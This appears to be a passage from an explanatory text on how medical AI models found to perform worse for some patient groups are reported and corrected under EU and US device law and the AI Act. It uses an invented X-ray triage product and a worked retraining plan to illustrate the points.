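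The first ratio is alarming, but it depends on 33 cases. If sensitivity in White patients had been 50%, the ratio would mean that the model caught about 11 of the 33, a sensitivity of about 33% with a 95% interval from 20% to 50%. The researchers did no formal test and called the comparison exploratory. They also suggested that the hospitals might move White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients, in which case the outcome would be biased but not necessarily the model. They urged hospitals to evaluate such models thoroughly, but did not report whether the eight hospitals in the study went on to use this one.

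UC Davis Health in California audited a model it built to predict which patients will need unplanned hospital or emergency care in the next 12 months. Care managers use the predictions to decide whom to call. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions for 114,311 patients with what happened between October 2021 and October 2022. The model underestimated risk for Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial patients relative to White patients, and for people in poorer neighbourhoods. The published differences appear to be in log odds. If so, the odds of needing care were about 14% higher for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same score. For example, if the White patient's risk was 20%, the Black patient's was about 22%.

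UC Davis Health has said that the team then used these results to choose a cut-off that reduced the underprediction. Patients above the cut-off don't join the programme automatically, because their doctors help decide who would benefit. Staff also began calling at different times of day, because some patients had said that competing demands made it hard to answer the phone. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not have revealed this barrier to care.

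## Reporting and correcting a gap found by an audit

In the invented audit, CXRDetectAI caught 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in the ethnic majority and 160 of 200 in a minority. NeurocareAI therefore knows of 60 missed cases and a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. Device law has detailed reporting rules for manufacturers, but legislators wrote most of them for single events, such as a pump that stops or an implant that breaks. The company may therefore have to report some of the missed cases but not the gap.

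### Incident and trend reports in Europe

Article 87 of the MDR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident can be a malfunction, a deterioration in performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer. It is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The link can be indirect, so a delayed diagnosis can count. Manufacturers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died or their health seriously and unexpectedly deteriorated, and within two days for a serious public health threat.

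A missed collapsed lung can meet this test if the patient got much worse while waiting. NeurocareAI could object that the program didn't malfunction, because the company never promised that it would catch every case. That objection is fair for a single miss, but weaker if the instructions give one sensitivity for all patients and the company knows the true figure for a minority is ten points lower. The information it supplied is then arguably inadequate, which is enough to count as an incident.

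If three of the 60 patients became seriously worse, the company should probably file three reports, each describing one patient's delay. An authority can agree to periodic summaries of similar incidents instead, which would at least bring the cases together.

Under Article 88, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks and may make the risk unacceptable. The European Commission's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) explains that manufacturers compare their counts with thresholds in their own risk analysis and include events worldwide. A later version, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), was still a draft in September 2025.

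Article 88 is difficult to apply to bias because it requires an increase over the frequency the manufacturer foresaw. Suppose NeurocareAI's file gave 15% as the expected share of collapsed lungs the program would miss. The program misses 10% in the majority and 20% in the minority, or 15% across the 400 cases, so the overall rate has not increased. If the file had given an expected rate of 15% for each group separately, the 20% in the minority might have counted as an increase.

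The Commission's draft also advises treating a new type of event as "expected" once the company has analysed it and quantified it in the technical documentation. A newly discovered gap could then become the baseline for later comparisons. The company itself must first decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The IVDR's reporting rule suits bias better than the MDR's. It requires makers of tests on human samples to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the test's stated performance. If the maker of an AI program that reads tissue slides had stated its sensitivity for each patient group, a shortfall in one group could count as such an increase. The MDR has no category for expected erroneous results, although software that reads X-rays regularly produces them.

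Article 83(4) fits an audit best. This EU rule requires a manufacturer whose surveillance reveals a need for preventive or corrective action to take it and to inform the authorities and, where applicable, the notified body, even if no patient has been harmed. But a company that judged a ten-point gap tolerable would see no need for action and so would have nothing to report. Action meant to prevent serious incidents is a "field safety corrective action". The company must report it in advance, except in an emergency, and send users a safety notice.

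### What Article 73 of the AI Act adds

From August 2028, the AI Act will require a separate report. Article 73 generally covers incidents including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, the text published by Osborne Clarke limits the requirement to those breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. The report is due within 15 days.

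A gap in sensitivity is a breach reportable under Article 73 only if it amounts to unlawful discrimination, which depends partly on the group affected. EU directives ban ethnic discrimination in healthcare and sex discrimination in services, but the directive on age and disability covers only employment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a wider ban, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. A program that misses more collapsed lungs in elderly patients might therefore harm many people without triggering a report. Even for ethnicity, a company can argue that the difference is justified. The company must decide that legal question itself, and a report would be an admission against its own interest.

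If the company does report, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies. This duty is probably the most useful part of Article 73 for addressing bias, because device regulators rarely have much experience with discrimination law.

An emergency triage program that is not a device will be subject to all of Article 73 of the AI Act from December 2027, including its rules on death and serious harm. A hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The MDR requires member states only to encourage hospitals and patients to report, but some, including Germany and France, have made reporting compulsory for hospitals. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had duties in Great Britain similar to those in the MDR for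 serious incidents and trends.

### American reports of injuries and corrections

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main American duties, which are in Part 803 of the device regulations. A manufacturer must report, normally within 30 days, if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. If a reportable event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, the manufacturer has five working days to report it. Under the regulation, a manufacturer may learn of that need from a trend analysis, so an audit could start the five-day period.

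The regulation defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, including claims in the labelling, or otherwise perform as intended. If NeurocareAI's label gave a sensitivity of 90% for a minority group and the audit found 80%, the company would have a strong reason to treat the shortfall as a malfunction. If the label gave only an overall figure, the company could say that the program performed as described.

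Hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to it. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions. A hospital that finds a ten-point gap but knows of no resulting death or serious injury therefore doesn't have to report it to anybody under Part 803.

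Under Part 806, a manufacturer must report a correction or removal within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. Relabelling counts as a correction, so adding a warning about low sensitivity in one group could require a report. Improvements that do not reduce a risk to health are exempt, which gives a company some room to describe a retrained model as an upgrade. That description would be hard to defend if the new version detected many more collapsed lungs in a group for which the old version had performed poorly.

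### One report at a time

Injury reports, like complaints, are too few to reveal a pattern. If CXRDetectAI missed 50 of 1,000 men with collapsed lungs and 150 of 1,000 women, and one in 50 missed patients suffered serious harm, the FDA would receive roughly one report about a man and three about women. If the program were equally accurate for both sexes, a set of four reports would still include at least three about women 31% of the time.

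Each report would also look ordinary, because an investigator would find that the software ran correctly and gave a wrong answer, as it does for some patients in every group. The investigator couldn't see the bias without knowing about the 1,800 collapsed lungs that the program caught, which nobody reports. Part 803 requires the patient's age, sex and weight if the manufacturer can reasonably obtain them, but it doesn't list ethnicity.

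Babic and colleagues examined AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of these reports, and linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports, but the four most reported product types in their table account for 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none. Having few reports is weak evidence of safety, since the database doesn't record how often hospitals use a device, and the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting.

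About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Two described deaths in which the device was reportedly not involved. The location of the event was missing from every report, so an analyst can't tell whether a model is failing at one hospital. In 73%, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Babic and colleagues conclude that bias and changes in the patient population don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction, which developed from rules for physical devices.

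Recalls are also rare. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers also searched the FDA's adverse-event database (MAUDE) and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reports for 826 devices. Yet 22 of the 43 recalled devices were among those 826, so these reports are a poor guide to which products have problems.

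Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Device type may explain some of this difference, because devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52. The problems that most often preceded a recall concerned use, software and wrong output. The study's results have no separate category for unequal accuracy between patient groups, so a recall for bias would be hard to find.

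*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, gives similar figures: 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a practical obstacle. Researchers had to sort reports partly by hand because device naming systems have no codes for AI and automatic language analysis was not accurate enough.

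The database also has gaps for devices of every kind. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study that found the FDA had let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result.

On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate AI errors, and called for more data on such errors in patient care. Healthcare providers can use the network to report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A network like this could collect near misses that hospitals don't have to report to the FDA, and someone reading reports from many hospitals may notice similarities between them. But it can't show how many cases the program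 got right. ECRI's monitoring project for the FDA could provide that number if the participating hospitals supply results by patient group.

### Choosing a correction

A company that accepts it must act has five main options, and the table shows whether each needs new approval. The European column covers the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the MDR, the company may also have to notify its notified body or get that body's approval.

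| Correction | New assessment under the AI Act? | New 510(k) in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Usually not | Usually not |
| Narrow the intended purpose | Arguably yes, if unplanned | Usually not, if the new use falls within the old one |
| Change the cut-off | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |
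| Retrain the model | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Usually, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| Withdraw the product | No | No |

A warning is quick to issue, but the hospital then has to compensate for the gap. Radiologists told that CXRDetectAI misses more cases in patients from one ethnic minority could read those patients' X-rays in order of arrival instead of relying on its priority tags. They would need to see each patient's ethnicity, though.

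Narrowing the tool's intended purpose, unlike withdrawing it, lets some patients still benefit. It works best when staff can easily recognise the excluded cases. If most of the extra misses are on portable X-rays, the hospital can set its image archive not to send them to the tool. Excluding an ethnic minority would be much harder to justify, because it would deny that group any benefit from the tool.

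Under the AI Act, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment, even if it improves the system. If a gap breached the Act, retraining that closes it affects compliance. Narrowing the intended purpose to protect patients also counts as altering it, although a company could argue that new instructions alone don't change the AI system.

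Providers can avoid much of this problem by planning. For systems that continue to learn after release, Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The article has no such rule for locked models, but the result is similar because the definition of substantial modification covers only unplanned changes. A provider that wants to correct a gap quickly should therefore describe the retraining, and its limits, before the first assessment.

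### A plan for retraining

The American equivalent is the predetermined change control plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final guidance on these plans, which the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, which may include better performance in a defined subpopulation. It also sets out how the company will develop and test each change, and assesses the benefits and risks, including bias. The company can make these changes without a new application only if it follows the plan exactly.

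The invented plan below would let NeurocareAI retrain CXRDetectAI for a group in which it performs badly.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An audit finds that sensitivity for collapsed lung is at least 5 points lower in one group, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
| Permitted change | Retrain on additional X-rays from that group. The inputs, intended use and type of model stay the same |
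| Test data | X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data: 400 collapsed lungs in the affected group, 800 in other patients, and 2,000 X-rays without one from each |
| Required gain | Sensitivity in the affected group rises by at least 5 points, and the 95% interval for the change is above zero |
| Permitted loss | The 95% intervals rule out a fall of more than 3 points in other patients' sensitivity, or 2 points in either group's specificity |
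| Stopping rule | Two attempts at most, each with a new test set. If both fail, keep the old version, restrict its use and apply to the FDA for any further change |
| After release | Return to the old version if the new one misses more than 17 of the first 100 collapsed lungs in the affected group |

The company tests both versions on the same X-rays. Suppose the old version catches 320 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the affected group. The new one catches 44 that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one caught, so it catches 352. If b is the number gained, c the number lost and n the number of cases, the 95% interval for the change is

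(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Sensitivity has risen from 80% to 88%, and the interval for the gain runs from 4.4 to 11.6 points, so the new version meets the first requirement.

Among the other patients, the new version detects 20 cases that the old one missed and misses 28 that the old one detected, out of 800. Sensitivity falls by one point, from 90% to 89%, and the interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.7, which is within the permitted loss. If the company had tested only 400 of these patients, with the same proportions, the interval would have extended to a fall of 3.4 points and the new version would have failed. Retraining to improve results for a small group can therefore require a large test on everyone else. If specificity also stays within its limit, the company can release the new version, and the gap shrinks from ten points to one.

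The limit of two attempts matters because a company that could retrain and test indefinitely would eventually pass by luck. Each attempt needs a new test set because developers who have seen the results can adjust the model to suit those particular X-rays. The post-release rule is less reliable. If the new version really catches 88% of cases, the company will wrongly go back to the old one about one time in 20. If it is no better than the old version, the company will detect this nearly three times in four.

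A company must have its plan in place before it finds the gap, and most changes to the plan need a new application. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device. The plan permits retraining but does not require it. The FDA recommends that labelling tell users about the plan and explain each update, so hospitals should at least learn what the company has changed.

According to Brown and Szewczyk, a new product must be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan. A competitor could therefore win clearance by matching the uncorrected version of CXRDetectAI even after NeurocareAI had corrected it, unless the FDA had separately cleared the corrected version and the competitor chose that one as its predicate.

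American, Canadian and British regulators have published shared principles for such plans, but *From Bench to Bedside* considers these principles "by no means settled".

### Separate cut-offs by ethnicity

A lower cut-off for the affected group can close a gap without retraining. Suppose 1,000 X-rays from a minority group include 20 collapsed lungs. At the standard cut-off, the program catches 16 of them and raises false alarms for 6% of the other patients. At a lower cut-off, it catches 18 and raises false alarms for 12%. The change finds two more collapsed lungs but adds 59 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a triage tool, where a false alarm mostly makes other patients wait a little longer, but it would be much harder to defend if each alarm led to a biopsy.

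The clinical case for separate cut-offs is that the same measurement can mean different things in different people. Doctors already use different thresholds for men and women in some blood tests for heart attacks. The American Diabetes Association advises doctors to consider testing overweight adults who have another risk factor for diabetes. It sets the body mass index threshold at 23 for Asian Americans and 25 for others because diabetes tends to appear at a lower weight in Asian populations. If a model gives ill patients in one group lower scores, a hospital that knowingly keeps a single cut-off is choosing to miss more illnesses in that group.

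The main ethical objection to using separate cut-offs for different ethnic groups is that ethnicity is a crude guide to the individual. Two patients with identical X-rays could get different tags because their recorded ethnicities differ. No single cut-off fits a patient of mixed ancestry, and a patient with no recorded ethnicity would get the default, which may be the wrong one. The kidney equation that raised Black patients' results was also based on clinical research, and it delayed some patients' access to transplants. A separate cut-off can also relieve the company of pressure to find out why its model performs badly.

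There are also strong legal objections to using a separate cut-off for an ethnic group. In the EU, treating one patient less favourably than another because of ethnicity is direct discrimination, which the race directive almost never allows an organisation to justify. The directive does let member states adopt measures that compensate for ethnic disadvantage, but a hospital would need a basis for this in national law. Article 4a of the AI Act allows the use of ethnicity data to correct bias but requires deletion once the bias is corrected, whereas a separate cut-off needs the data for every new patient. The hospital would therefore have to rely on another data protection exception, such as the one for providing healthcare.

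In the United States, the civil rights office treats race as a highly suspect input. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions under the Constitution and the federal statute that also bans race discrimination by hospitals with federal funding. The case wasn't about medicine, but a court reviewing a clinical model that uses race might well demand strong evidence that no method without race would work.

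A company can often correct a gap between ethnic groups without using ethnicity data. In the X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, the research model detected 59% of enlarged hearts on images taken from back to front, the preferred view, and 46% on images taken from front to back, which is common for patients who can't stand. A separate cut-off for each view could help every patient too ill to stand. If most of CXRDetectAI's extra misses are on portable X-rays, the company should try this first. A cut-off by ethnicity is defensible at most as a temporary measure, when the gap is large, its cause is unknown and a false alarm does little harm.

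### Who can force a company or hospital to act

| Body | What it can demand | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Documentation, data sets and further tests | Restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fundamental rights body, under Article 77 | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority, and a test if that is not enough | Use its powers under national law |
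| FDA | Records during an inspection, and surveillance data by order | Seek seizure, an injunction or penalties, or order a recall |
| US civil rights office | A hospital's records | Negotiate changes, refer the case to the Justice Department or start proceedings to end federal funding |

A notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate, but it must give reasons, and it can't do so if the manufacturer corrects the problem by the deadline the body sets. It is a cautious enforcer because it can't fine anybody and the manufacturer pays for its services, although withdrawing the certificate would keep the product off the EU market.

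Market surveillance authorities have stronger powers. They can obtain the full training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for their task, so an authority could run its own comparison between groups if the data record each patient's group. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have not settled the question.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a breach can give the company at most 15 working days to correct it. Under Article 82, it can also order action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or rights. In Osborne Clarke's text, device law procedures replace these for devices where device law protects people equally well. The MDR also lets authorities act against an unacceptable risk, so a company that followed every procedure could still have to correct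 a dangerous gap.

Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Member states set the penalties for breaches of the MDR.

Article 77 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, which leaves a serious gap for clinical AI. An equality body could use it to investigate an emergency triage program but not CXRDetectAI. If the triage program's documents weren't enough to establish whether discrimination had occurred, the equality body could also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For other devices, the equality body depends on its national powers and on the information the authority shares. In Great Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a public hospital has met its equality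 duty and serve a notice requiring the hospital to comply.

The FDA can order a recall only if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm to health. A gap of a few points in a triage tool is unlikely to meet that test, since a radiologist still reads every X-ray. The agency would more likely ask the company to correct the problem voluntarily, and most recalls begin that way. The civil rights office has power over hospitals and others that receive federal money, but usually not over the company that made the model.

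### Whether patients and researchers can see an audit

Patients have no general right to obtain an audit or to require one. Anyone in the EU who believes that a company or hospital has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The complainant doesn't get access to the file, and the authority must protect trade secrets. A patient may also ask for an explanation of a decision based on an Annex III system if it significantly affected her. The explanation covers the system's role in her case, so it wouldn't show whether the system works worse for people like her.

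The AI Act gives researchers no special right of access to data on clinical models, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms. In the United States, anyone can search MAUDE and the FDA's list of recalls. Freedom of information requests may produce more, but the FDA withholds confidential commercial information. Where freedom of information laws cover public hospitals, researchers can also request a hospital's own audit, though the hospital may withhold parts of it to protect patients' privacy or the supplier's secrets.

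A lawsuit can force a company or hospital to hand over internal tests, but the claimant usually needs some evidence of discrimination first. Employees sometimes know more than claimants do, and EU whistleblower rules protect staff who report breaches of the AI Act, which could include a company's failure to act on a gap it had found.

For most researchers, the practical way to do an audit is to work with a hospital, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The hospital has the scores and the outcomes, and can compare them without the manufacturer's training data. It should check its purchase contract first, because a confidentiality clause may prevent it from publishing the results.
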